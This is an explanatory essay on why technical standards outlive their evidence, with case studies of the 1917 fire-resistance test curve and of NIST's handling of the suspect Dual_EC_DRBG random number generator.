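# Why technical standards and safety specifications persist after their technical basis fails

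## What a technical basis is and how it can fail

Laboratories test how long walls, floors and columns withstand fire by heating them along a fixed temperature curve, which is essentially the one engineers set out in 1917. Buildings, furnishings and fire science have changed a great deal since then. Technical requirements often last this long, and some last even though the evidence or reasoning behind them has failed.

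The usual definition of a technical standard comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A note under the definition adds that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. The note is only advice, so a document with consensus and approval but no scientific basis is still a standard. ISO (1976) was stricter because it included the scientific basis in the definition itself, along with consensus and approval.

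In the same 1976 vocabulary, a technical specification is a document that lays down the characteristics of a product or service, such as its quality, performance, safety or dimensions. Anyone can write one, including a single company for its own suppliers. A requirement is one demand in such a document, for example that a door must hold back fire for an hour or that a water pipe must have a certain diameter.

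The technical basis of a requirement is the evidence, model or assumptions that people offered to show that it achieves its purpose. Some requirements depend on evidence more than others. *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010) distinguishes standards that specify the features of a product, the meaning of terms, the outcome to achieve, or the steps of a process. An outcome standard, such as a rule that a building's taps must deliver a set number of litres a minute, states its purpose almost directly. A rule about pipe diameter serves the same purpose only if pipes of that width deliver enough water, and somebody has to show that they do.

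The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a standard as voluntary and a "technical regulation" as mandatory. Companies can also write rules for themselves. For instance, a frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and no standards body has to approve it.

### From proposal to withdrawal

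A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains standards, usually through committees that decide by consensus. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, a computing practitioner's account, describes an informal phase that starts well before any committee meets, when someone with an idea looks for allies, funding and an organisation willing to house the project. The organisation also wants a benefit, such as publishing revenue or more members.

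Standards bodies follow different formal steps. ISO and the IEC now share one rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), though ISO told its committees to keep using the earlier rules until 5 October 2026. The members are national standards organisations, and those that sign up to work actively on a committee are called its participating members. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve a new project, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee collects comments and revises the text until its chair judges that consensus exists.

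Consensus here means that no important group of stakeholders keeps up its opposition on a substantive issue, and that the committee has tried to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the opposition, but they need not succeed.

The draft next goes to all the national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, a final draft usually follows, with a six-week vote under the same thresholds. Votes against a draft count only if members give technical reasons for them, but votes in favour need no reasons. The procedure therefore tests objections to a draft more thoroughly than the case for it, and a draft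 with a weak technical basis can pass if nobody involved has the knowledge or motive to challenge it.

Who helps write a standard matters for the same reason. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, in *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), asks that voluntary consensus bodies be open to interested parties, hear appeals, and let no single interest dominate. In practice, according to *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, each participant is influenced by professional pride and by loyalty to an employer, the standards organisation, a country, and friends. Some want the standard to describe what their products already do.

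ISO/IEC automatically cancels a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, but a published International Standard has no such limit. The committee must review the first edition within five years, and can then confirm it for up to 12 years at a time, as often as it likes. The standard is withdrawn only if someone proposes it and the committee agrees. By contrast, a Publicly Available Specification, which a committee can issue quickly to meet an urgent need, lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another kind of document.

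A standards body or regulator formally ends a requirement by withdrawing it. A withdrawn requirement can stay in use because laws, contracts and purchasing rules may already depend on it.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which a law adopts an outside standard by naming it, often in a specific edition. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a rule that incorporates a standard to give the standard's title, date and edition and to state that the publication is a requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the incorporation to the approved edition and excludes future revisions.

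Suppose an agency adopts the 2010 edition of a standard, and in 2020 the committee finds a serious error, publishes a new edition and withdraws the old one. The 2010 edition remains the law until the agency changes the rule and publishes a notice of the change.

When a law names a fixed edition of a private standard, later revisions have no legal effect until a legislature or regulator adopts them. *Engineering Rules*, a legal review in Notice & Comment of JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy's history of standard-setting, therefore seems too optimistic about such laws when it suggests that standards incorporated by reference may suffer less from being out of date. The review observes that legislatures and regulators are biased toward inaction, so their rules become outdated long before anyone revises them, while private bodies, on Yates and Murphy's account, adapt faster. But the same bias can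 delay the adoption of a private body's revisions.

Government purchasing is another route. In 2016 the Office of Management and Budget directed federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in procurement and regulation, instead of standards written only for government, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that wrote or chose a government-only standard had to report why. "Impractical" included cases where the standard would be ineffectual, so agencies did not have to adopt a rule that plainly failed. But they also had to weigh how widely the market, other agencies and the states already used a standard, and whether knowledge had changed since its last revision. Wide use counts in a standard's favour under that test, even if the standard is widely used only because other agencies require it.

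Under the same policy, agencies ordinarily needed to give less scrutiny to mainly empirical standards for measurement or testing methods than to standards with less objective content. This is partly reasonable, since test methods seem neutral, but a precise, repeatable test can still measure something that has little to do with the danger outside the laboratory.

Private contracts often require suppliers to meet standards that the law does not. Companies with long supply chains want some assurance about suppliers they have never visited, and, as Notice & Comment recounts, this demand gave rise to the ISO 9000 standards for business processes. A supplier may legally ignore such a standard but still lose the customer. The assurance comes from conformity assessment, the testing, certification and auditing that show that a product or organisation meets a standard. Assessors do not normally check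 whether the standard's requirements achieve their purpose.

In American injury cases, breaking a safety regulation establishes a breach of duty unless the defendant has some explanation, while compliance helps the defendant but is generally not conclusive. A company that privately thinks a regulation is obsolete therefore has good reason to keep meeting it, and possibly to pay for something better as well.

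### Three ways a basis fails

A technical basis has failed when there are no longer grounds for expecting the requirement to deliver its promised benefit. Most complaints about technical requirements have nothing to do with this. A requirement can be expensive, irritating or badly drafted and still deliver its benefit. Many motorists disliked seat-belt laws, but their dislike was not evidence that belts failed to save lives. Cost can be a good reason to repeal a rule, because the benefit may not be worth the money even when the basis is sound.

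Sometimes new evidence refutes the technical basis. The hash function SHA-1 computes a short fingerprint of a digital file. Finding two different files with the same fingerprint was supposed to be infeasible, but researchers have since produced such pairs.

In other cases the original reasoning was sound, but conditions changed. Programmers of early computers recorded years with two digits to save scarce memory, which produced errors once dates ran past 1999. Failures of this sort are easy to miss because they don't depend on anyone discovering a mistake, and anyone who checks the original work will find it correct for the conditions it was meant for.

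A requirement may also never have had a technical basis. The published standard for the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, gave no verifiable account of how its fixed constants were chosen. Critics of such a requirement have no evidence to refute and can only point out that it is missing. Defenders can reply that no one has proved any harm, which wrongly shifts the burden of proof to the critics. The requirement may still work, because committees often rely on experienced judgement when they have little data, and that judgement is sometimes right before anyone can demonstrate it.

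Real cases can combine these failures. A limit that began as a guess may seem well founded for years, stop fitting conditions as they change, and only then be contradicted by a study. All of these failures result in an outdated requirement, one that is still in force or in general use although its technical basis has failed.

### Why keeping it can still be rational

Part of a standard's value comes from everyone following the same one, and that part survives when the technical basis fails. An outdated requirement is therefore often not a blunder. Notice & Comment argues that, for parts that must fit together and perform consistently, almost all market participants probably value a definite, uniform rule above the particular rule that would suit them best. If every factory uses the same screw thread, it hardly matters whether the committee chose the thread's angle for a good reason.

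This argument supports safety requirements less strongly. A common fire test does help builders and inspectors compare walls, but a worker who breathes a solvent gains very little from knowing that the same inadequate limit applies in every other factory. According to the review, voluntary standard-setting probably works less well for safety than for compatibility, partly because the parties may see one side's gain in safety as the other's loss.

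Changing a standard also costs money. Its installed base is the equipment, software, buildings and trained people that already depend on it, and the switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to move to another standard. Timmermans and Epstein add that people tend to stop noticing standards and take them for granted, which may be part of why standards are slow and costly to change. When the switching cost is high and the old requirement does little harm, it is sensible to keep it.

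There may also be no better standard to adopt. A crude fire test can still distinguish a wall that fails in ten minutes from one that stands for two hours. Withdrawing it before a replacement exists would leave builders with no test.

So persistence alone does not prove a mistake, but these defences have limits. Switching is mostly a one-time expense, while a bad requirement does harm every year, so a delay that was justified at first can become unjustified without anyone reviewing it. The people who weigh the expense against the harm may also not be the people who bear them. Consumers and workers rarely have formal seats in standard-setting, and engineers or large buyers speak for them, if anyone does. Even when each user chooses sensibly, users can fail to move to a better standard although they would all gain if they moved together, which economists call excess inertia.

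### Three dates

Knowing how long each part of a delay lasted helps distinguish a reasonable delay from a bad one. Three dates make it possible to compare cases as different as a fire test and a password rule: when someone publicly showed the failure, when the responsible body acknowledged it, and when the requirement ended, either because it was withdrawn or because people stopped using it.

The first date needs a public demonstration, because outsiders cannot act on private doubts inside a committee. If the basis never existed, the date is when somebody publicly showed that the evidence was missing. Acknowledgement means that the body responsible for the requirement accepted the problem in its own name; a critical paper by one of its members is not enough. The end is often the hardest to date, because a requirement can be formally withdrawn years before or after people stop using it. When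 that happens, both dates matter.

If the responsible body takes a long time to acknowledge a failure after it has been demonstrated, this suggests that the body had trouble recognising the evidence or admitting it. If the requirement stays in force long after the acknowledgement, something else is keeping it in place, because the body has already conceded the technical point. The last date is left blank for requirements that are still in force.

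## The standard fire test for buildings: a 1917 curve still in use

A "two-hour wall" is a wall whose sample lasted two hours in a furnace. To get that rating, a manufacturer sends a sample to a laboratory, which fits it into the side of a gas-fired furnace. Floors, roofs and columns go into a second, horizontal furnace. If the element has to hold up part of a building, the laboratory also puts a load on it. The operators adjust the fuel so that the gas temperature follows a fixed curve, which rises very fast for ten minutes and then more slowly, without ever falling.

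The American version of the curve is in ASTM E119, a standard from the body once called the American Society for Testing and Materials. SFPE's *Reference Manual For the P.E. Exam in Fire Protection Engineering* lists the curve's main points in Fahrenheit. The international version, ISO 834, is T = 20 + 345 log₁₀(8t + 1), where t is the time in minutes and T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The two versions differ by at most about 60°C at the points below.

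| Minutes | ASTM E119 (°C) | ISO 834 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 538 | 576 |
| 10 | 704 | 678 |
| 30 | 843 | 842 |
| 60 | 927 | 945 |
| 120 | 1,010 | 1,049 |
| 240 | 1,093 | 1,153 |
| 480 | 1,260 | 1,257 |

A sample can fail in three ways. It can collapse under its load, crack so that flames get through (a failure of integrity), or get too hot on its far side (a failure of insulation). The first British standard set the insulation limit at a temperature rise of 139°C. This figure came from a 1926 American standard and seems to go back to experiments on when small blocks of wood ignite. The rating is the number of minutes before the first failure that matters for that type of building element. Building rules require a minimum rating, such as 60 minutes for the floors of a block of flats.

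### From a London garden to the building regulations

Edwin Sachs, a London architect, led the British Fire Prevention Committee, which formed after a large warehouse fire in 1897. Sachs complained that dishonest traders were selling unsafe materials as "fireproof", and his committee tested such claims in a furnace. At an international congress in London in 1903, he proposed the term "fire-resisting" instead, with three classes of protection: temporary (at least 45 minutes), partial (90 minutes) and full (two and a half hours). Law and Bisby (2020), in *The Rise and Rise of Fire Resistance*, conclude from the records that "full" protection meant that the structure should survive burnout, a fire that consumes everything combustible in the room. Temporary protection only had to last long enough for escape and firefighting.

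Ira Woolson, an American professor, attended the congress and later chaired a National Fire Protection Association committee on the subject. In 1917 the committee replaced Sachs's classes with four-hour, two-hour and one-hour protection, and Woolson proposed a tentative temperature curve for all test furnaces to follow. In 1915 he had described the work to his colleagues as "feeling our way in an entirely unknown field". In 1917 he urged them to get the curve as nearly right as possible before adopting it, because afterwards "it will be pretty hard to change it".

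It is unclear why the committee chose those temperatures. Babrauskas and Williamson, in *The Historical Basis of Fire Resistance Testing*, attribute the curve to a consensus among interested organisations that had looked over earlier tests. Others have claimed that the temperatures on the curve match the melting points of metals, or the rate at which a crew could stoke a wood fire. Gales, Chorlton and Jeanneret (2020), in *The Historical Narrative of the Standard Temperature–Time Heating Curve for Structures*, searched digitised journals, society minutes and newspapers from the period and found no evidence for either claim, or for any other basis for the temperatures. The committee may have had good reasons that it didn't record, but nobody can check them now.

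Simon Ingberg, who ran fire resistance research at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), tried to relate the furnace test to fires in real buildings. NIST's *Test of the Severity of Building Fires* describes how he built two single-storey buildings, one 4.9 by 9.1 metres and the other 9.1 by 18.3 metres, and furnished them as offices and record rooms with furniture, shelving and discarded paper. He set them alight, adjusted the window openings to make the fires as severe as possible, and let the contents burn out. He measured the temperature at 35 to 40 points in the smaller building and 100 in the larger.

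Ingberg used ten of these tests to work out how many hours in the furnace matched a given weight of combustible material, and he published the results in 1928. A room with 49 kilograms per square metre of floor was equivalent to one hour on the standard curve, and one with 290 kilograms to seven and a half hours. An official could now estimate how much combustible material a typical office contained and look up the rating the office needed.

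Britain adopted the American curve in 1932, in the first edition of its standard, BS 476. The drafting committee had considered other curves, including one from Sachs's old committee, but by then the differences between them were small. In 1946 the Fire Grading Committee combined Ingberg's results with British ones and decided that offices and flats needed one hour of fire resistance to survive burnout. Model by-laws, issued in 1952 for local authorities to adopt, required one hour for residential buildings taller than 50 feet, but only half an hour for lower ones with more than two storeys.

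The half-hour rating was supposed to give people time to get out and perhaps give the fire brigade time to intervene. Nobody expected these buildings to survive burnout. British law therefore used the same unit for two different aims from the beginning, and a reader of the by-laws could easily have assumed that a 30-minute building was half as good at the same job as a 60-minute one.

### The equal-area rule

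Ingberg's real fires grew, peaked and died down, so their temperatures did not follow the standard curve. To compare a real fire with the standard one, he plotted both temperatures against time and measured the area between each curve and a chosen baseline temperature. If the areas were equal, he treated the fires as equally severe.

If we join the American points in the table with straight lines and take room temperature, 20°C, as the baseline, the area between the baseline and the first hour of the curve is about 45,000 degree-minutes. Two simplified fires have about the same area. One burns at a steady 1,020°C, which is 1,000 degrees above the baseline, for 45 minutes (1,000 × 45 = 45,000). The other burns at a steady 520°C for 90 minutes (500 × 90 = 45,000). Under Ingberg's rule, each fire is equivalent to an hour in the furnace.

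The hotter fire is the greater threat to a steel beam. Severe fires heat a structure largely by radiation, which rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature. The hotter fire, at 1,293 kelvin, therefore radiates about seven times as intensely as the cooler one, at 793 kelvin ((1,293 ÷ 793)⁴ ≈ 7.1). It lasts half as long, so it gives off about three and a half times as much radiant heat in total. A bare steel beam in the cooler fire cannot get hotter than 520°C, however long the fire burns, but in the hotter fire it can reach temperatures at which steel has lost most of its strength.

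The choice of baseline also changes the result. With a baseline of 300°C, the same two fires have areas of 32,400 and 19,800, so they no longer count as equal. The hotter, faster fire is not always the worse one. Some steelwork is coated with paint that swells into an insulating layer when heated. Gales and colleagues note that slow heating can damage this steelwork more, because the paint may not activate.

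Ingberg acknowledged that the rule was an approximation and said he had found no better measure that was convenient to use. NIST's historians add that this remains true. But Dougal Drysdale, whose textbook on fire is a standard one, wrote that the rule has no theoretical justification. The fire engineer Margaret Law reviewed its many successors in 1997 and suggested that equivalent furnace time is not useful for design.

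### What the furnace leaves out

A room fire needs air as well as fuel. Two offices with the same weight of furniture can have very different fires if one has larger windows, a higher ceiling, or paper on open shelves instead of in steel cabinets. According to a review published by ASTM, *Fire Load, Fire Severity, and Fire Endurance* (1970), Ingberg recognised that ventilation mattered but did not treat it as a separate variable. Fujita, a Japanese researcher, emphasised ventilation, and others around the world extended his work.

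Also in 1970, T. Z. Harmathy and T. T. Lie wrote in an ASTM publication that fire resistance is, strictly, "not a measure of the actual performance of an element in fire". Kunio Kawagoe said his ambition was to abolish the test. Law wrote in 1981 that the curve was physically unrealistic and contradicted what was known about fires. All four were among the most respected people in fire science.

The second problem is that laboratories test one element at a time. In a building, a hot beam expands and pushes against its columns, and a sagging floor may pass its load to the parts around it. A frame can therefore survive even if one of its beams would have failed in the furnace, or collapse even if every part passed. Law and Bisby cite the collapse of 7 World Trade Center as a case where interactions between elements were decisive. They also mention a fatal structural failure at a car park in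 Gretzenbach, Switzerland, caused by the way the structure behaved while cooling. The furnace temperature never falls during the rated period, so the test cannot detect this kind of weakness.

Sometimes the test does not match the building's layout. Graham Couchman of the Steel Construction Institute writes in *What is fire resistance?* that English guidance allowed manufacturers to test load-bearing light steel walls with fire on only one side, although a fire could reach some of these walls from both sides at once.

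When a laboratory tests a structure that burns, such as a timber floor, the structure itself gives off heat, so the operators turn down the gas to stay on the curve. A timber floor and a concrete floor can therefore get the same rating even though the burners supplied less heat to the timber one. In a real building, the heat from the timber adds to the fire. The Fire Grading Committee recognized part of this problem in 1946, when it recommended that buildings meant to survive burnout be made of incombustible material. Engineers now use the same test for large timber buildings, which that recommendation would have excluded.

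Despite these criticisms, testers can still use the furnace to rank similar walls, provided that the walls do not themselves add fuel. But an hour's rating does not mean an hour's survival in a real fire. The claim that it means a building will survive burnout relies on a rule with no physical justification and assumes average contents, which a particular building may not have.

### Why furnace minutes survive

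Woolson's curve was meant to help compare building materials, but furnace minutes have since become a unit of measurement. Legislators write requirements in these minutes, manufacturers use them to advertise doors and boards, laboratories have built furnaces to measure them, and engineers learn to design with them. Showing that the minutes do not match real fires does not give these groups another measure to use.

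The unit would also be much harder to replace than most. Furnace minutes can't be converted into performance in a realistic fire with a fixed multiplier, the way horsepower can be converted to watts. Two products with the same rating may behave differently in a fire that is hotter or slower than the test, or that starts to cool. Each product would have to be retested or recalculated, and regulators would then have to decide what result was good enough.

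Regulators have mostly avoided that decision. Law and Bisby argue that nobody has clearly defined adequate performance in a fire, and that a required rating lets the people responsible for a building avoid the question. For example, the English figure of 120 minutes for buildings over 30 metres, introduced in 1992, was a compromise between a national advisory committee and London's district surveyors, who wanted to keep a two-hour requirement from the old London rules. As far as Law and Bisby can tell, it was not based on an analysis of fires in tall buildings. The two sides could compromise easily because they used the same unit, even though neither could say how much safety the extra minutes would provide.

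In 2001, Paul Stollard, a civil servant in Scotland, had the fire resistance requirements there rewritten as "short", "medium" and "long" because he thought numbers misled people about how long a structure would last in a fire. This was probably an improvement, but it changed how the requirements were labelled more than how buildings met them.

Better laboratory methods exist. *120 years of structural fire testing* describes one that uses a movable bank of propane-fired radiant heaters and controls the heat reaching the sample's surface instead of the temperature of the surrounding gas. Its developers report good repeatability at low cost. A laboratory could buy such a machine, but its customers would still need a rating expressed in minutes to sell their products.

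### The case for keeping it

The main argument for the test is that it is simple and repeatable enough for a builder to compare a wall tested this year with one tested decades ago, but this holds only up to a point. SteelConstruction.info's *Fire testing* explains that furnaces that nominally follow the same curve can differ a good deal in severity. A plate-shaped temperature sensor warms up more slowly than a small bead, so operators who use plates must burn more fuel to keep the reading on the curve. Europe adopted plate sensors to make furnaces more alike, but the American standard did not adopt them.

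The other argument for keeping the curve is its century of use. Serious structural failures in fire are rare, and Law and Bisby, who criticize the system, still conclude that it has been good enough for most buildings and most fires. In Fire Engineering's *Unlike Wine, Fire Tests Don’t Get Better with Age*, Glenn Corbett, a fire science professor and former assistant fire chief, asks how anyone knows this, since American fire departments do not assess fire resistance in their national incident reports. In his experience, fires get through rated walls and floors more often than people admit.

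Corbett has a point about the evidence. Most fires never leave the room where they started, thanks partly to sprinklers, alarms and fire brigades, so most rated structures never face the fire they were rated for. We can therefore learn little from the low number of collapses about whether the rated times are right. But the low number does show that keeping those times unchanged has done limited harm, which is a reasonable argument against rushing to replace them.

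Designers of unusual buildings do not have to use furnace minutes. In England the official guidance, Approved Document B, is only one way of complying with the fire safety regulations. An engineer can instead estimate the fire from the size of the rooms, their contents and their ventilation, and then calculate how the whole structure would respond. Couchman thinks this can save a lot of money. But the housing ministry observes that industry tends to treat the guidance as a default minimum. Engineers who model a realistic fire also sometimes convert the answer back into equivalent furnace minutes, and SFPE, the American society of fire engineers, includes an appendix on this conversion in its guide to fire exposures.

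### Britain drops BS 476 and keeps the curve

Britain is now getting rid of BS 476. BSI, the British standards body, had already proposed withdrawing parts of it in the late 2000s because, as a member of the European standards organisation, it had to withdraw national standards that conflicted with European ones. According to BSI's *The changing status of the BS 476 standard series* (2025), companies objected that people would think they could no longer use the tests, which Approved Document B and several countries outside Europe still relied on. BSI withdrew the parts but kept selling them, with a note in each foreword that it had retained them for markets outside the EU. Builders in England could still use them, but European rules prevented BSI from revising them.

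The Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017 drew public attention to the arrangement. In *Approved Document B (Fire Safety)*, a letter from the housing ministry to building control bodies, Palmer (2024) announced that the British classes would end in two stages. The guidance dropped the classes for roofs and for "reaction to fire" (how much a material feeds a fire) on 2 March 2025. The classes for fire resistance stay until 2 September 2029, and some projects already under way by then can still use them.

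Fire doors account for most of the delay. *Removal of national classifications*, MHCLG's cost assessment, estimated that 424 manufacturers did not yet test to the European standard, and 400 of them made fire doors. About 2,677 products would need a new test or assessment, at £10,710 for each door test. The ministry put the net cost over ten years at £27.9 million, or £38.6 million if industry failed to develop a cheaper way of assessing similar products together. The largest item was £18.1 million for redesigning doors, because the European test covers a complete set, including the frame and hinges. Industry said it needed at least five years.

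The manufacturers also dispute that anything was wrong with their doors. The BWF Fire Door Alliance, a trade body, says that the Grenfell inquiry's concerns about the British classes related to the cladding's reaction to fire, not the fire resistance of timber doors. It adds that all the timber doors the government tested after the fire passed the 30-minute standard, and that the doors in the data its members submitted lasted 46 minutes on average. This is good evidence that the doors do what the test requires, but it cannot show that the test resembles a real fire.

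The curve will not change in 2029. BSI's *Fire resistance tests general requirements*, the European method that remains, prescribes the same ISO 834 curve that BS 476 already used. Ratings will still be in minutes, and the ministry expects only about 5% of timber fire door products to need stronger materials. Even this modest change, from one furnace test to a very similar one, will have taken about 20 years from BSI's first proposal. Changing the unit would affect every rated product, not just those of a few hundred manufacturers.

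### The three dates

The failure of the curve's technical basis was shown in 1970, when Harmathy and Lie published their criticism through ASTM itself, alongside a review of the evidence on ventilation. In 2020, a search by Gales and colleagues first made clear that the justification for the curve's individual points was missing.

ASTM has partly acknowledged the failure of the test's technical basis, though it is not clear when it first did so. It concedes in E119 that the furnace exposure does not represent all fires, and that real fires can be more or less severe. It presents the results as a relative measure for comparing similar building elements, but this does not mean it accepts that building codes should stop relying on fire ratings in minutes.

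The requirement to use the curve remains in force in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States, although English guidance will drop BS 476's fire resistance classes on 2 September 2029.

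## Dual_EC_DRBG: a suspect random number generator kept by its standards committee

Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four random number generators that NIST, the US standards agency, published in a 2006 standard for federal agencies to choose from. Its users therefore had three alternatives, whereas builders had no other unit to replace furnace minutes. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have picked ones that let them predict its output. NIST continued to approve it for another six years.

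Encryption relies on keys, which are long numbers that an eavesdropper must not be able to guess. To make them, a computer first collects a small amount of unpredictable data, called a seed, from sources such as keyboard timings, mouse events and disk activity. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues describe in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* how a deterministic random bit generator (the "DRBG" in the name) stretches this seed into a much longer string of bits that look random. The same seed always gives the same string, so anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate everything it produces until the computer adds a fresh seed. An eavesdropper can then calculate the keys and read the messages without breaking the cipher.

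### Two points and a hidden number

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it. A computer can do this quickly even if the multiplier has 78 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find a multiplier that large from the starting point and the result.

The standard contains two public points, P and Q. The generator's state is a secret number, s. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and one of the standard's two official authors, describes each round as two multiplications. The generator first multiplies Q by s, turns the result into a number, and outputs that number with some bits removed. It then multiplies P by s to get the new s.

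An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of sQ, but needs sP to work out the generator's next state. Normally there is no practical way to compute sP from sQ. But if the eavesdropper knows a number a such that P = aQ, then sP = s(aQ) = a(sQ), and the eavesdropper can find sP by multiplying sQ by a, without knowing s. For example, if s is 5 and a is 3, the output comes from 5Q and the next state from 5P, which equals 15Q. The eavesdropper gets 15Q by multiplying 5Q by 3.

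The missing bits do little to prevent this. The version that uses 256-bit numbers drops 16 bits, so the eavesdropper has 65,536 possibilities to try and can use the next output to identify the right one.

Nobody can tell from *P* and *Q* alone whether someone knows *a*. Finding *a* from the points is infeasible, but a designer can easily choose *a* first and then calculate *P* from *Q*. A designer can rule this out by deriving the points from a published starting value through a function that is impractical to reverse. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US government systems, designed the generator and supplied its points. It told NIST only that it had produced them in a secure, classified way.

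NIST later asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review what happened. The board's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), contains NIST's own account and separate reports by seven experts. One of them, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, reports that in October 2004 NIST staff asked where the points came from. The answer, in an exchange with the company Cygnacom, was that the NSA had said not to talk about it.

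The points were therefore defective even if nobody had sabotaged them. A random number generator should be unpredictable to everyone who doesn't know its secret state, and NIST had only the NSA's assurance that the generator met this requirement with these points.

### From the first warnings to removal

The generator began in a draft by X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. NIST and the NSA did most of the work on that draft, and in 2005 NIST started turning it into a publication of its own, SP 800-90.

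Some participants knew about the danger by then. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, part of a website where cryptographers collect research on the generator, traces this knowledge to patent applications by Certicom, an elliptic-curve specialist. The applications, the earliest from January 2005, described how to exploit the points and how to choose safe ones. X9 members also discussed the problem, but Kelsey recalls that it "didn't seem like a real threat".

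In early 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, and separately Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed that the output was slightly biased. The bias mattered little in practice, but it broke the standard's rule that nobody should be able to distinguish the output from random bits. NIST could have fixed it by dropping more bits from the output, which would also have made the possible back door impractical, since every extra missing bit doubles the number of guesses. The NSA argued that the fix was unnecessary, NIST accepted this, and SP 800-90 came out in June 2006 with the bias still there.

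The two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented their result in August 2007 at Crypto, a leading cryptography conference. According to Project Bullrun, their slides' title referred only to the "possibility of a back door" in the generator. When the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised the problem in *Wired* that November, NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret numbers, and so had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time".

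In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and cited the generator as an example of the agency's efforts to weaken encryption. On 10 September NIST advised everyone to stop using it and reopened the standard for comment. In April 2014 NIST published a draft without the generator. It explained that new elliptic curve points might have solved the problem, but the public no longer had confidence in the algorithm. NIST published the final version in June 2015, having announced that it did not intend to allow a transition period.

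### Validation locked in the suspect points

X9 and NIST responded only weakly to the warnings before 2013. They kept the NSA's points and added a procedure that let manufacturers generate their own points in a verifiably random way. As far as NIST knows, nobody ever used the procedure.

Manufacturers had good reason to use the points printed in the standard. Since 1995 NIST has run a validation programme in which laboratories test whether cryptographic products, called modules, follow its standards. Agencies have to follow those standards, so manufacturers hoping to sell to the government want a certificate. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) quotes the rule that products needing certification had to use the printed points. NIST also advised manufacturers to use them "to avoid using potentially weak points".

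A laboratory would therefore certify a product that copied the suspect points, but not one that replaced them. The laboratories were doing their job, but each certificate made the generator look more trustworthy and added to the installed base. In *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (cr.yp.to blog, 2014), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein counted 73 certificates issued for the generator between July 2008 and March 2014, all after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

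Few of these products depended on the generator, however. GCN (2013), a trade publication for government technology staff, found 66 validated implementations that included it, only six of which offered no alternative. NIST (2014) noted that some products might need only a change of settings. Switching therefore cost most users little, unlike retesting thousands of fire doors.

### Why NIST and X9 kept it

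In 2014 NIST's staff gave the visiting experts an unusually frank account of their mistakes. Kelsey's *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* sorts these mistakes into four categories: reliance on the NSA, an insular editing committee, group dynamics, and poor records.

NIST relied on the NSA because it had no specialists in elliptic curves on its staff. Its few cryptographers were short of time and concentrated on the generators they had contributed. Deferring to the NSA had also worked before. The agency had strengthened the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, using a method that outside researchers understood only years later, and had corrected a flaw in the hash function that became SHA-1. But it had also pushed for a shorter key in the Data Encryption Standard, which weakened the cipher and gave NIST reason to check the agency's advice.

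The editing committee was insular partly because X9 did not make its drafts public, which made it hard to get comments from academics. When criticism came, the editors ignored it or played it down. Many of the same people also wrote NIST's parallel publication, and Steven Lipner of Microsoft, one of the visiting experts, concluded that NIST copied parts of the X9 text without fully reviewing them. Approval by both bodies therefore gave users less independent assurance than they might have thought.

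The generator also had an advocate on the committee, and the NSA wanted existing devices to comply with the new standard. According to NIST, the Defense Department was already using the generator as originally specified. At least one manufacturer had also built it with the original points.

Preneel points out that the installed base, a common argument for leaving a standard alone, is a very weak one here. Two phones must use the same cipher to talk to each other, but each can generate random numbers in its own way. NIST could have approved other points without breaking any existing device or cancelling its certificate. The installed base was a reason to let old devices keep their points for a while, but not to require those points in new ones.

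Poor records made the other problems worse. People raised the same concerns repeatedly, in meetings and informally, and NIST didn't consistently record who had answered them or how. When NIST tried after 2013 to reconstruct its decisions, it had trouble finding old drafts, minutes and internal analyses. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but said he had too little information to decide whether it had also been complicit.

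### What research on consensus explains

Much of this is consistent with economic research on standards committees. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the choice of a standard as a game in which everyone gains from agreeing on one design, but each firm gains extra if the design is its own. The larger that extra gain, the harder a firm fights for its design. An installed base is an important source of such conflict because firms want to protect what they have already built.

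The consensus rules of accredited committees can improve quality, because participants must compare designs openly, but they can also cause long delays when some participants can block a decision. In one model that Farrell and Simcoe discuss, the committee becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Committees reach agreement more often than competing firms in a market do, but take longer.

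These models mostly concern the choice of a new standard. Once a standard exists, the same rules favor members who want to keep it. The old text remains in force while the committee argues, so they can block a removal by preventing a decision, even if they don't win the argument.

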